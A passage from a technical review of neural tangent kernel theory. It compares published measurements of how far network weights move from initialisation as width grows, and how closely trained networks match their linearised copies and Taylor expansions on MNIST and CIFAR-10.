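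Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, used settings closer to ordinary practice. They wanted to know why very wide networks do not generalise worse than narrower ones, and suspected that training keeps the weights within a limited distance of their initial values. They trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using SGD with batches of 64 images, and measured the absolute distance from initialisation over all weights and biases.

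In one experiment, they trained on MNIST with cross-entropy loss until, for at least 99% of the images, the logit of the correct class was at least 10 above all the others. The other experiments used squared loss. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, gives their settings:

| Data | Learning rate | Loss at which training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01, with momentum 0.9 | 0.001 |
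| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, random labels | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Two MNIST classes, some labels random | 0.01 | 0.1 |

They also trained on MNIST at a learning rate of 1.0 without momentum.

In these experiments, the distance mostly stayed constant or fell as the networks widened. At the largest widths, it sometimes rose slightly, in proportion to the logarithm of the width. The pattern was the same for both datasets, both losses, and real and random labels.

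Training every network to the same loss makes the comparison fair, because the outputs then have to change by a similar amount at each width. After a fixed number of steps, a network might have moved less only because it had learned less. With cross-entropy loss, a stopping rule of this kind is essential, because the logits would otherwise keep growing and the distance would depend on how long training ran. The rules in the table differ in strictness, however, with some runs continuing to about 1% of the initial loss and others, including those with noisy labels, only to about 10%.

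### More data and noisier labels

The distance also depended on the data. With clean labels, it grew roughly as m^0.25 to m^0.4, where m is the number of training examples, so ten times as many examples moved the weights about 1.8 to 2.5 times as far. It grew faster with m in narrower networks and with noisier labels. For a fixed number of examples, the distance increased with the share of random labels.

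The linearised model behaves in a similar way, because errors along eigenvectors of the kernel with small eigenvalues take the most movement to remove. Real labels tend to lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread the error evenly over all of them. If the outputs start at zero and the labels are random values of ±1, the earlier formula for the squared distance has an expected value of

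Σ 1/λ_i ≥ m²/Σ λ_i = m/k

where k is the average kernel value of an image with itself. To fit random labels exactly, the weights of a linearised model must therefore travel a distance that grows at least as fast as √m. The measured exponents for clean labels are below ½, as this picture suggests. But the agreement is weak evidence that the networks were linear, since fitting arbitrary labels should take more movement in almost any model.

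### Why the distance stayed flat

Nagarajan and Kolter left open why the distance does not depend on width. Part of the answer lies in their initial weights. They used the Xavier rule (also called Glorot initialisation), which gives each weight a variance of

2/(inputs to the layer + outputs from the layer)

For an n × n hidden matrix, the Xavier rule gives a weight variance of 1/n, as in the standard parameterisation. In the first layer, the standard parameterisation keeps the variance fixed because the number of inputs is fixed. Under the Xavier rule, the first-layer variance falls as about 2/n once the width is well above the input size, which is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

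Each activation in the first hidden layer is then of order 1/√n, so the vector of n activations keeps a fixed length instead of growing as √n. As a result, the output's gradient does not grow with width. Nagarajan proves a bound on its length that depends on the depth, the input and the distance moved, but not on n. The same learning rate therefore works at every width, and the parameters must move a distance that does not shrink with n to change the output by a fixed amount.

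This does not put the network in the kernel regime. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so multiplying the first layer's activations by √n and dividing the output layer by √n leaves the function unchanged. Doing this to a wide Xavier network gives exactly the scaling in the μP row of the earlier table, including the constant learning rate. A ReLU network with Xavier weights and a fixed learning rate should therefore keep learning features however wide it becomes.

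In the two-layer linear network with a single input and Xavier initialisation, the weights in both layers have a variance of about 2/n, so the kernel starts at about 4 at every large width. Raising the output from 0 to 1 under gradient flow increases the kernel to √20, or about 4.47. The kernel changes by 12% and the weights move a distance of about 0.49, whether n is 1,000 or a million. The distance is also constant in the NTK parameterisation, but the change in the kernel shrinks to zero as n grows.

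Lee and colleagues' networks and Nagarajan and Kolter's thus showed similar trends in absolute distance, although their scalings lead to opposite limits. The difference should be clearer in the relative distance of the hidden matrices, which falls as 1/n in Lee and colleagues' networks and as 1/√n in Nagarajan and Kolter's if the absolute distance is exactly constant across widths. Nagarajan and Kolter report the direction of the trend but do not fit an exponent, and in some experiments the distance fell as width increased. Their measurements therefore do not establish which limit the networks were approaching at the widths tested.

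### Movement of single units and single weights

In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) measured the angle between each hidden unit's trained and initial weights. They used networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They concluded that the optimiser has to adjust the hidden units less as their number grows.

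That conclusion is compatible with a total distance that doesn't change with width. If the hidden layer's weights move a total distance of 1, spread evenly over n units, each unit moves by 1/√n, which is 0.1 with 100 units and 0.01 with 10,000. The angle also leaves out changes in length, so it is zero for a unit whose weights all double.

*Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (Jesus, Antunes and colleagues, 2020) measured the per-weight movement. It trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units each on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and HASYv2, which has about 150,000 training images of handwritten symbols in 369 classes. The networks used Xavier weights, cross-entropy loss and SGD at a learning rate of 0.1. Training usually lasted 1,000 epochs, far beyond when the networks began to overfit.

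To compare widths fairly, Jesus and colleagues measured how far each network's weights had moved when it first reached a given loss. The weights of wider networks had moved less. Some narrow networks never reached the lower losses. On Fashion MNIST, for example, no network of width 10 reached a loss of 0.1, while networks of width 100 reached losses a thousand times smaller.

To make the movement visible, they also set some of the weights between the two hidden layers to zero before training on HASYv2, so that a picture of the weight matrix showed the letter "a". The letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 epochs in a network of width 512, but in a network of width 256 it faded and then disappeared when the loss suddenly shot up. On this dataset, networks narrower than about 300 units could train well for a while and then diverge in this way, and their per-weight movement jumped at the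 same time. Wider networks did not diverge.

In the wide networks, most weights ended very near their initial values. Weights that started large tended to grow further in the same direction. A different kind of experiment, by Zhang, Bengio and Singer, also suggests that initial weights remain important. Lee and colleagues report that trained networks in that experiment often still worked after a layer was reset to its initial weights, but not after the layer was given new random weights.

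The evidence from Jesus and colleagues does not establish their suggestion that SGD can find good solutions only near the initial weights. They used one learning rate throughout, so the networks that moved far were also the ones that trained unstably or were too small for the task. In the catapults described earlier, the weights move far from initialisation and the loss still ends low.

### Larger steps, momentum and smaller initial weights

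In *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020) trained networks with one hidden layer of n units on MNIST, varying both the width and the rule for setting learning rates. They scaled the sum over hidden units by 1/√n, as in the NTK parameterisation. The theoretical rule gives both layers the same learning rate, while the rule they call practical makes the output layer's rate √n times higher. Under both rules, the average distance from initialisation fell as the network widened.

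The higher rate for the output layer can move its weights far from their initial values, which violates the usual assumption of the kernel theory. Fang and colleagues argue that this does less harm than the same movement in the first layer would, because only the first-layer weights act through the nonlinearity.

At a fixed width of 5,000, a large learning rate or momentum increased the distance between the initial and final weights. Both also improved the network's performance and made its linear approximation worse. Width alone therefore does not determine how far the weights travel, although the effect might still fade in wider networks.

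Smaller initial weights also made it easier to leave the kernel regime. Fang and colleagues started most of their networks with first-layer weights of variance one, but they also tried a variance of 1/d, where d is the input size. For MNIST, d is 784, so the initial weights are 28 times smaller and the same absolute movement is 28 times larger relative to them. A variance of about 1/d is common in practice, and they note that its effect is noticeable when the network is not much wider than its input.

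Weight decay also moves the weights, by pulling them towards zero. If it shrinks every weight by 10%, the relative distance is at least 10% in a network of any size, and the absolute distance grows in proportion to the length of the initial weight vector, which increases with width.

### Comparing the measurements

An example shows how much the three measures can differ. The MNIST networks of Jesus and colleagues have 784 inputs, two hidden layers of width n, ten outputs and Xavier-initialised weights. If training moved the weights by an absolute distance of exactly 5 at every width, the initial lengths and the number of weights would determine the other two measures.

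| Width | Number of weights | Initial length | Absolute distance | Relative distance | Per-weight movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89,400 | 17.2 | 5 | 29% | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 1.79 million | 43.6 | 5 | 11% | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 | 108 million | 107 | 5 | 4.7% | 0.00048 |

From the narrowest network to the widest, the absolute distance from initialisation does not change, but the relative distance falls about sixfold and the per-weight movement about 35-fold. Whether the networks move equally far at every width or movement almost vanishes with width therefore depends on the measure used.

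The same reasoning reconciles the published measurements. The entries marked "calculated" follow from the measured trend and the size of the initial weights.

| Study | Distance measure | Parameterisation | Learning-rate rule | Trend with width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, first and last layers | Relative | NTK | Constant, as prescribed | Falls as 1/√n |
| Lee and colleagues, hidden matrices | Relative | NTK | Constant, as prescribed | Falls as 1/n |
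| Lee and colleagues, each layer | Absolute (calculated) | NTK | Constant, as prescribed | Flat |
| Nagarajan and Kolter | Absolute | Xavier | Constant | Flat or falling, sometimes a slight rise at the largest widths |
| Nagarajan and Kolter | Relative (calculated) | Xavier | Constant | Falls as 1/√n where the absolute distance is flat |
| Jesus and colleagues | Per-weight, at equal loss | Xavier | Constant | Falls |
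| Fang and colleagues | Average distance | NTK | Same rate in both layers, or √n times higher in the output layer | Falls |

The results in the table are consistent with one another. The relative and per-weight measures fall with width in every study that reports them, and the absolute distance stays flat or falls, except for the slight rises at large widths. For the standard parameterisation with a learning rate proportional to 1/n, the theorem predicts that even the absolute distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. None of the measurements in the table used that parameterisation and learning rate together.

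These experiments date from 2020 or earlier and used small, fully connected image classifiers. In 2025, Haas and colleagues found learning rates of about 1/√n, which allow a rough calculation for more recent practice. With plain SGD in the standard parameterisation, a step at such a rate moves a hidden matrix by a relative distance of order 1/√n, much as in the Xavier networks.

With Adam, the relative distance need not shrink as the width n grows. Each step changes a weight by about the learning rate, so if that rate falls as 1/√n, as the initial hidden weights do, each step changes the matrix by the same fraction at every width. Suppose the rate is 0.001 at a width of 1,000, where a typical initial weight is 0.032. The first step then changes a weight by about 3%, as it would at a width of 100,000. Later steps may partly cancel, so the size of each step does not determine the final distance.

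### Why distance does not settle the question of linearity

How much a layer's output changes depends on both the direction and the distance its weights move. A hidden matrix of width n = 10,000, initialised with weight variance 1/n, has a Frobenius norm of about 100. If training moves it by a distance of 1, the relative distance is about 1%.

If that movement points in a random direction, it changes the inputs to the next layer's units by about 1% of their typical initial size. But gradient steps align the weight changes with the activations coming into the layer, and a movement of the same length in that direction can change the next layer's inputs by about 100%. The absolute distance, relative distance and per-weight movement are the same in both cases, but the effect on the features can differ by a factor of about 100.

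If the absolute distance stays at 1 as the width n grows, the effect of the random movement shrinks as 1/√n, but the aligned movement still changes the next layer's inputs by about as much as their initial size. A flat absolute distance and a shrinking relative distance therefore don't show whether the features have barely changed or changed completely.

How fast the relative distance shrinks with width is more informative than the fact that it shrinks. For hidden matrices trained with SGD, a decline proportional to 1/n fits the kernel regime, and one proportional to 1/√n fits feature learning. Even the rate is not conclusive, because, as in the earlier examples, a nonlinear output breaks linearity without any extra movement, and training only the output layer preserves linearity at any distance.

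Distance can also give too pessimistic a picture of training. Balboni and Bacciu (2022), in *An Empirical Verification of Wide Networks Theory*, tested a step common to many convergence proofs, which uses distance to bound how far a kernel's smallest eigenvalue can fall. If the smallest eigenvalue starts at 1 and the kernel matrix changes by 5 in norm, the bound allows the eigenvalue to reach zero, even if the change affects only directions with large eigenvalues.

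The experiments used networks of 6 and 9 layers, all of width 500, trained on 50 to 500 images from CIFAR-10. They tracked the matrix of inner products between the hidden features of each pair of images, which is the kernel when only the last layer trains. The bound on this matrix's smallest eigenvalue based on distance from initialisation deteriorated quickly and became useless with many examples, while the actual eigenvalue deteriorated much less. In networks trained with cross-entropy, the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest singular value generally rose only slowly. At higher learning rates, it rose sharply at first, then fell steadily and ended below its starting value.

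Balboni and Bacciu kept every network with accuracy above 12%, where guessing gives 10%, so some may have learned very little. All the networks had the same width, so the experiments don't measure how the gap between the bound and the actual eigenvalue changes as networks widen. The results do show that weights can move too far for a convergence proof to apply while the kernel stays well enough conditioned for training to succeed.

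## Networks trained beside their linearised copies

Training a network and its linearised copy side by side directly tests whether the linearised model describes the network. Both start from the same θ₀ and use the same data, and experimenters compare their outputs, losses, accuracies and kernels during training. Published results range from nearly identical curves to linearised copies that are 40 percentage points less accurate than the original networks.

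### How the comparison works

With squared loss, a closed-form solution gives the linearised copy's outputs at any training time, without training the copy. For other losses, researchers usually train the copy with the same optimiser as the network. When the copy's weights move from θ₀ to θ, its output changes by the derivative of the network's output at θ₀ in the direction θ − θ₀. Standard software computes this derivative without storing a separate one for every weight and image.

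The strictest comparison trains the network and its linearised copy at the same learning rate, on the same batches in the same order, because a rate that suits one should suit the other if they behave alike. Tuning the copy's rate separately shows how accurate a linear model with these features can be, but it does not test whether the two follow the same path during training.

The share of images on which two classifiers disagree is at least the difference between their accuracies. If one is right on 82% of images and the other on 41%, they must give different answers on at least 41% of them.

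### Close agreement at small learning rates

Lee and colleagues report the most favourable evidence. They chose learning rates small enough for training to approximate gradient flow. In their main example, they trained a fully connected network of width 2,048 to distinguish horses from planes. The loss, the outputs on single images and even single weights stayed close to the linearised predictions throughout training. The table gives the settings for this and three other comparisons, all of which used the NTK parameterisation and showed good agreement.

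| Network | Width | Training images | Loss | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 2,048 | 256 from CIFAR-10, two classes | Squared | 0.01 |
| Convolutional, 3 hidden layers | 512 | 128 from CIFAR-10, two classes | Squared | 0.1, momentum 0.9 |
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 2,048 | 50,000 from MNIST | Cross-entropy | 1.0, momentum 0.9 |
| Wide residual network | 1,024 | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | Squared | 1.0, momentum 0.9 |

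Dividing these rates by the width gives their equivalents in the standard parameterisation, so the residual network's rate of 1.0 corresponds to about 0.001. Lee and colleagues also repeated the first comparison in the standard parameterisation, at a rate of 0.005/2,048, or about 2.4 millionths. The outputs were again nearly identical, so the agreement does not depend on the unusual parameterisation.

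The residual network is the most impressive case because it learned from all of CIFAR-10, in batches of eight images. It and its linearised copy agreed, but training ended well before the network reached the accuracy its architecture can achieve. Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, note that the network seems to have reached a little under 80% accuracy on its training images, and that a gap in test accuracy was opening between the two models towards the end. Bai, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Taylorized Training*, put the final test accuracies at about 70% for the network and 65% for the copy. Networks of this type normally do much better on CIFAR-10, and Bai and colleagues got 88% and 92% from theirs.

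Lee and colleagues then varied the width and the amount of data separately, and measured the root-mean-square difference between the final outputs of the two models. With 128 training images, the difference shrank as the networks widened. This held for fully connected networks with up to 16 layers, convolutional networks with up to 32, and residual networks with 10 and 16. The difference grew when they increased the training set from 32 to 4,096 images. They suggest that widening a network can offset the effect of more data. The largest training set was less than a tenth of CIFAR-10, however, so this test does not show how much wider a network would have to be for the full dataset.

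Under cross-entropy, networks also agree with their linearised copies only for a limited time, as expected when the logits never stop growing. Lee and colleagues trained tanh networks on two classes of CIFAR-10. The narrower networks separated from their copies early, and the gap between the logits later became large. The wider networks stayed close to their copies for longer.

### Ordinary learning rates and higher-order expansions

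Bai and colleagues ran the comparison under conditions closer to normal practice. They used the standard parameterisation, cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and flipped images, and SGD with a large initial learning rate that later fell in steps. For each network they tried four initial rates from 0.01 to about 0.32 and kept the largest at which the network trained stably. For both of their residual networks this was about 0.03, which is about 30 times Lee and colleagues' rate when that is converted to the standard parameterisation. They trained for 160 or 200 epochs (passes through the training set).

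Besides the linearised copy, they trained expansions of second, third and fourth order. The expansion of order k is

f⁽ᵏ⁾(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Σ_{j=1}^{k} (1/j!) dʲ/drʲ f(x; θ₀ + r(θ − θ₀)), with the derivatives taken at r = 0

The second-order term includes the products of two weight changes, which the linearised model leaves out. In the two-layer linear network described earlier, these products account for all of the linearisation's error, so the second-order expansion is exact and reproduces the catapult. A deeper network also has products of three or more changes, which the second-order expansion leaves out.

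All the models for a given architecture started from the same weights and used the same training settings. These are their test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Linearised | Second order | Third order | Fourth order | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer convolutional, 128 channels | 41.3% | 61.6% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| 4-layer convolutional, 512 channels | 49.0% | 70.1% | 75.3% | 76.2% | 85.9% |
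| 16-layer residual, narrower | 50.2% | 65.8% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 88.1% |
| 16-layer residual, wider | 55.3% | 71.7% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 91.7% |

Bai and colleagues describe the linearised networks as typically over 40% worse than the full networks. The accuracy gaps are 36 to 40 percentage points, or 40% to 49% of the full network's accuracy. The fourth-order models come within 10 to 13 points of the full networks.

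Moving from a first-order to a second-order Taylor expansion adds 16 to 21 points, more than the next two orders combined. Much of the gap between the linearised copy and the full network therefore comes from pairs of weights changing together, the kind of effect that makes the kernel drift. Widening the convolutional network fourfold adds about 8 points to the linearised copy and 4 to the full network, so the gap narrows only from 40 points to 37.

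Accuracy is a loose measure, so Bai and colleagues also compared the direction in which training had changed the test logits. In the 128-channel network, the cosine of the angle between the full network's change and that of the third- or fourth-order model stayed above 0.8 throughout. The linearised model's cosine was clearly lower. A cosine of 0.8 still leaves 36% of the squared length of the change unaccounted for. The fourth-order model was also much better than the linearised one at reproducing how far each layer moved.

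A Taylor series is reliable near its starting point, but further away, adding terms can make it less accurate. For a network with one hidden layer in the NTK parameterisation, Bai and colleagues prove that the error of the order-k expansion is at most of order n^(−k/2), where n is the width. Ignoring constant factors, this bound at n = 10,000 is 0.01 for the linearised model and 10⁻⁸ for the fourth-order one. The proof assumes that the nonlinearities are smooth and that only the hidden layer is trained, by gradient flow over a fixed time. Bai and colleagues say that it mainly explains the start of training, and they leave large learning rates as an open problem.

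They also doubt that switching to the NTK parameterisation would resolve the question. The switch can make a finite linearised network more accurate, but it makes the full network less accurate, as it did for Lee and colleagues' residual network. The gap in accuracy between the two models therefore narrows partly because the full network does worse.

### Widening standard convolutional networks

Samarin and colleagues varied the width much more. They multiplied the width of every hidden layer in LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, by factors of up to 60. The standard LeNet has 6 to 120 channels or units per layer, so the widest version has 360 to 7,200. They also widened AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, by factors of up to 4, and trained it to distinguish ten kinds of snake using 13,000 images from ImageNet.

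The experiments used squared loss, ordinary initial weights, batches of 32 images, momentum of 0.9 and 100 epochs of training. Of the learning rates tried, 0.1 was the best or nearly the best for the original networks at every width, and all the LeNet results below use it. The AlexNet copies have their own, higher rate of 1.

| Images | Network | Width | Copy's test accuracy | Network's test accuracy | Gap in points |
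|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | Standard | 93.2% | 99.2% | 6.0 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 60 times | 98.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | Standard | 42.3% | 62.5% | 20.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 60 times | 65.6% | 78.8% | 13.2 |
| Snakes | AlexNet | Standard | 35.2% | 53.8% | 18.6 |
| Snakes | AlexNet | 4 times | 39.2% | 57.0% | 17.8 |

On MNIST, widening LeNet nearly closed the gap in test accuracy between the network and its linearised copy. At standard width, the copy did about as well as logistic regression on the raw pixels and made more than eight times as many errors as the network. At 60 times that width, it made about twice as many, with an error rate of 1.1% against the network's 0.6%. The predictions of these two widest models can therefore differ on at most 1.7% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, widening improved both models a great deal but shrank the gap by only a third.

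Samarin and colleagues also tracked the outputs of LeNet and its linearised copy on individual MNIST images. At standard width the outputs diverged immediately, and they still differed clearly at three and five times that width. They became more alike in wider networks.

The AlexNet results can't establish whether widening the network fourfold brought it any closer to its linearised copy. When the copy used the network's own learning rate, the accuracy gap was about 25 points at standard width and 21 at four times that width. Raising the copy's rate to 1 cut the gap to about 18 points at both widths, which removed most of the apparent progress towards the kernel regime. Each figure also comes from a single run and a test set of 500 images, where chance alone gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about two points.

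The copies also fit their training images poorly, reaching 43% accuracy for the standard LeNet on CIFAR-10 and 55% for AlexNet. Part of the reason is that fitting ten outputs on 50,000 images means solving 500,000 equations, and the standard LeNet has only about 60,000 weights. But the widest LeNet has hundreds of times more weights than equations, and its copy still did not fit them all. Samarin and colleagues suspect that many of the equations are nearly redundant, so that SGD can fit the remaining differences only along directions with very small eigenvalues. They measured the effective rank, a count of the directions that matter, of the gradient matrix for 600 images. It was far below the matrix's 6,000 rows, though it rose with width. A real network can avoid this problem by changing its kernel.

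### Linearising after some training

A linear description that fails at θ₀ may still hold later in training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tested this mainly on ResNet20, a narrow residual network with 16 to 64 channels per layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9.

To track the empirical tangent kernel, they defined the distance between two kernel matrices K and K′ as

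S = 1 − Tr(KK′ᵀ) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying a whole kernel by a constant gives a distance of zero, so S registers only changes in the relative sizes of the entries. For two images that start with no similarity and end with half the similarity that each has to itself, S is about 0.11.

The kernel changed rapidly in the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slower, steady speed. A run with a constant learning rate gave the same pattern, so the usual drops in learning rate during training do not explain the slowdown.

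Fort and colleagues then trained the full network, linearised it at the weights it had reached, and trained only the linearised model from there. Linearising after three or four epochs cut the test error to a third or less of the error from linearising at θ₀. After 30 to 90 epochs of full training, the linearised model performed as well as a full network trained for 200 epochs. On ResNet20 without batch normalisation, a second-order expansion had a lower error than the linearised model at every starting point, but it also needed a period of ordinary training first.

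They also tested whether the large learning rate was the cause. From each starting point, they trained the real network at a rate of 0.001, about the lowest at which it would converge within 1,000 epochs. The real network still clearly outperformed the linearised one when they linearised in the first few epochs, but the two did about equally well when they linearised later. So at this width, reducing the learning rate a hundredfold did not make the early part of training linear.

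Fort and colleagues report in their appendix that they trained the linearised models for 200 epochs and the real ones for up to 1,000. This is a weakness because linearised models tend to learn slowly, so the margin may partly reflect the shorter training. However, the researchers stopped each linearised model at its best test error, which favours the linearised models.

The early epochs also determine the region of weight space where training ends. Fort and colleagues copied a network at different points in training, then trained the two copies on different random batches. The error rose steeply along the straight line between their final weights if the copies separated at the start, but this rise almost disappeared if they separated after two or three epochs. The real network's advantage over the linearised one faded at about the same time. A linearisation at θ₀ therefore misses the epochs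 that determine where training ends.

In a further test on a wider residual network, Fort and colleagues put the weights learned by the linearised model into the real network. The real network's accuracy did not improve at all, even though the linearised model did better the later in training they made it. The linearised model's weights had evidently moved beyond the region in which the linearisation describes the real network.

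Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, repeated this work with LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They confirmed that the kernel changes fast over roughly the first 2,000 steps, but disagreed that training then becomes linear. From step 2,000 onwards, the kernel's distance from any chosen reference point first rose and then levelled off, as if it were moving inside a narrow cone. Test accuracy kept improving the longer they waited before switching to linearised training, especially after step 2,000, so the kernel's continued movement seemed to be useful.

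Zhou and colleagues fixed the total at 10,000 steps, so switching later left fewer steps of linearised training. A switch at step 8,000, for example, left only 2,000. Some of the benefit of switching late may therefore come from replacing slow linearised steps with faster ordinary ones. They also found one case with no clear division into two phases, where the kernel kept changing throughout.

### Tasks that favour the linearised copy

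The real network was more accurate than its linearised copy in all these experiments, but Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) showed in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* that the linearised copy can be the more accurate of the two. They kept the CIFAR-10 images and replaced the labels. In each new task, an image's label was the sign of one eigenfunction of the network's initial kernel, a pattern of outputs that the linearised model learns at a speed set by its eigenvalue.

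Several architectures, including LeNet and ResNet18, were trained for 100 epochs with logistic loss, momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that started at 0.05 and decayed. Both the networks and their linearised copies were less accurate on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues. ResNet18 also took longer to fit these eigenfunctions, and its weights moved further. The same tasks were therefore hard for both kinds of model, but the copies were considerably more accurate.

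These tasks come from the copy's own kernel, so they favour the copy. In a second set of tasks, the label depended on which side of a plane the input lay, and the plane's direction varied from task to task. The initial kernel again predicted which directions convolutional networks would learn easily, but this time the networks were much more accurate than their copies. A linearised model can therefore rank tasks by difficulty while greatly overestimating or underestimating a network's accuracy on any one of them.

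The way the kernel changes during training explains this. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the alignment of a target function f with the kernel as the average of f(x)Θ̂(x, x′)f(x′) over pairs of inputs. Training raised this alignment much more for the function the network was learning than for others. For example, when LeNet learned to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, the kernel's first 50 eigenvectors captured a much larger share of the labels after training than before. A kernel that becomes more aligned with its target in this way fits the training data quickly, but it also fits accidental patterns in the training labels.

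They demonstrated this by training ResNet18 on the 400th eigenfunction beside two linear models, one with the network's initial kernel and one with its final kernel. The model with the final kernel learned much faster than the one with the initial kernel but was much less accurate on new images, with accuracy close to the network's. A few epochs of ordinary training were enough to make the kernel generalise worse on this task. Linearising later in training therefore gives a model that resembles the trained network more closely, which improves accuracy on CIFAR-10's real labels but reduces it on these artificial ones.

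### Learning rate, width, data, training time and loss

Most of these studies differ from one another in several settings at once, so a comparison between two of them can't isolate a cause. Some experiments did change one thing at a time, or nearly so:

| What changed | Study | Effect on the match |
|---|---|---|
| Width, at small learning rates | Lee and colleagues | Outputs closer in wider networks |
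| Width, at a rate of 0.1 | Samarin and colleagues | Accuracies closer for LeNet, unclear for AlexNet |
| Number of training images | Lee and colleagues | Outputs further apart with more images |
| Number of training images | Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues | Accuracy gap mostly at larger sizes |
| Learning rate of the real network | Fort and colleagues | Early gap remains at 0.001 |
| Point of linearisation | Fort and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues | Later linearisation closer to the full network |

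The learning rate is the most obvious possible explanation. In the standard parameterisation, Lee and colleagues used 2.4 millionths for their fully connected network, and Samarin and colleagues used 0.1. Even if Lee and colleagues summed the loss over all 256 images instead of averaging it, which would make each step 256 times larger, Samarin and colleagues' rate would still be about 160 times higher. Fang and colleagues' experiments are also consistent with the learning rate having a large effect.

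But a high learning rate cannot fully explain the separation. LeNet's linearised copy trained stably at a rate of 0.1 with squared loss, which rules out a catapult caused by the initial kernel, yet the standard-width LeNet still separated from its copy. Samarin and colleagues concede that a much smaller rate might have improved the match, but they think feature learning is the main cause. The low-rate test on ResNet20 supports them, at least for narrow networks. Large steps may well add to the separation in ordinary training, since the largest curvature of the loss exceeded the catapult threshold of 2/η for a time early in Fort and colleagues' full-rate runs.

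Width also matters, but it does not account for which networks stayed close to their linearised copies. The widest LeNet, with layers of up to 7,200 units, scored 13 points higher than its copy on CIFAR-10, while Lee and colleagues' residual network had 1,024 channels and a gap of about 5 points. Widening a network also does not bring it closer to its linearised copy under μP. For deep linear networks at a fixed learning rate, *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) derives that the kernel under μP changes at about the same speed at every width.

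The amount of data has the most consistent effect on how closely networks match their linearised copies. On CIFAR-10 split into two groups of five classes, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the two were similarly accurate when the training set was small. The weights also ended closer to θ₀, where the linearisation is more accurate. These findings fit the theory, in which more examples generally mean smaller eigenvalues and a longer path for the weights. Comparisons on a few hundred images are therefore a poor guide to results on full datasets.

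Shorter training, like a smaller learning rate, keeps a network closer to its linearised copy. A network that stops at 80% training accuracy has fitted mostly the parts of the target that the kernel learns quickly, and fitting the slower parts changes the kernel most. The wide residual network had both a small learning rate and unfinished training, so it is hard to tell how much of its good agreement comes from stopping early.

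Cross-entropy makes a network more likely to separate from its linearised copy late in training, but this can also happen under squared loss, as it did with LeNet and AlexNet. None of these studies changed only the loss.

The most useful missing experiment would be to train the wide residual network at several learning rates, with the same width and data, until every run reaches the same low training loss, and then compare each run's outputs with those of the linearised copy.

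## Tests of the infinite-width kernel's predictions

A trained network is harder to predict from the infinite-width kernel than from its own linearised copy. Most tests of the kernel's predictions compare only test accuracy, which can show that the kernel is wrong about a network but not that it is right. Two classifiers that are each right on 58% of the images could agree on every image, or disagree on as many as 84% if their mistakes don't overlap.

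Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, simulated a regression problem with 1,000 data points and used two kernels to predict a third of the points from the rest. One was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. The other was the covariance kernel of the same network before training, which corresponds to training only the output layer. The typical error was 0.0629 for the NTK and 0.0634 for the covariance kernel, so accuracy alone could not show which kernel better describes a real network.

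Real networks of width 10,000 had errors about three times as large, at 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two. Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between wide networks and the NTK does not hold well in practice. But they drew the data from the NTK, which guarantees that the kernel does well. They also trained the networks for a fixed number of epochs at a small learning rate, so unfinished training may explain part of the gap. The network with two hidden layers trained for twice as many epochs as the network with one, so its lower error may not come from the extra layer.

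### Finite and infinite networks on CIFAR-10

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), several of whom had worked on the 2019 theorem on wide networks, ran a much larger comparison in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. They trained networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss. In the basic setting, they kept the learning rate at or below the threshold above which the linearised model diverges. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. One convolutional design flattens the last layer's feature maps into a vector before the output layer, and the other averages each channel over the whole image.

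Kernel regression with the NTK gives the mean output over random initialisations, so the fairest comparison is with an ensemble, which here averages the outputs of 64 networks with different initial weights. These are the test accuracies in the NTK parameterisation:

| Model | Fully connected | Convolutional, flattened | Convolutional, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 46% | 61% | 81% |
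| Single linearised copy | 49% | 56% | about 70% |
| Ensemble of networks | 58% | 71% | 85% |
| Ensemble of linearised copies | 58% | 65% | not available |
| NTK | 58% | 67% | 77% |
| Single network with weight decay, large learning rate and early stopping | 55% | 77% | 82% |

A single fully connected network is 12 points less accurate than the NTK, but an ensemble of these networks matches the NTK. Most of the gap therefore comes from the random initial weights. Subtracting a network's initial output from its predictions raises its accuracy from 46% to 52%.

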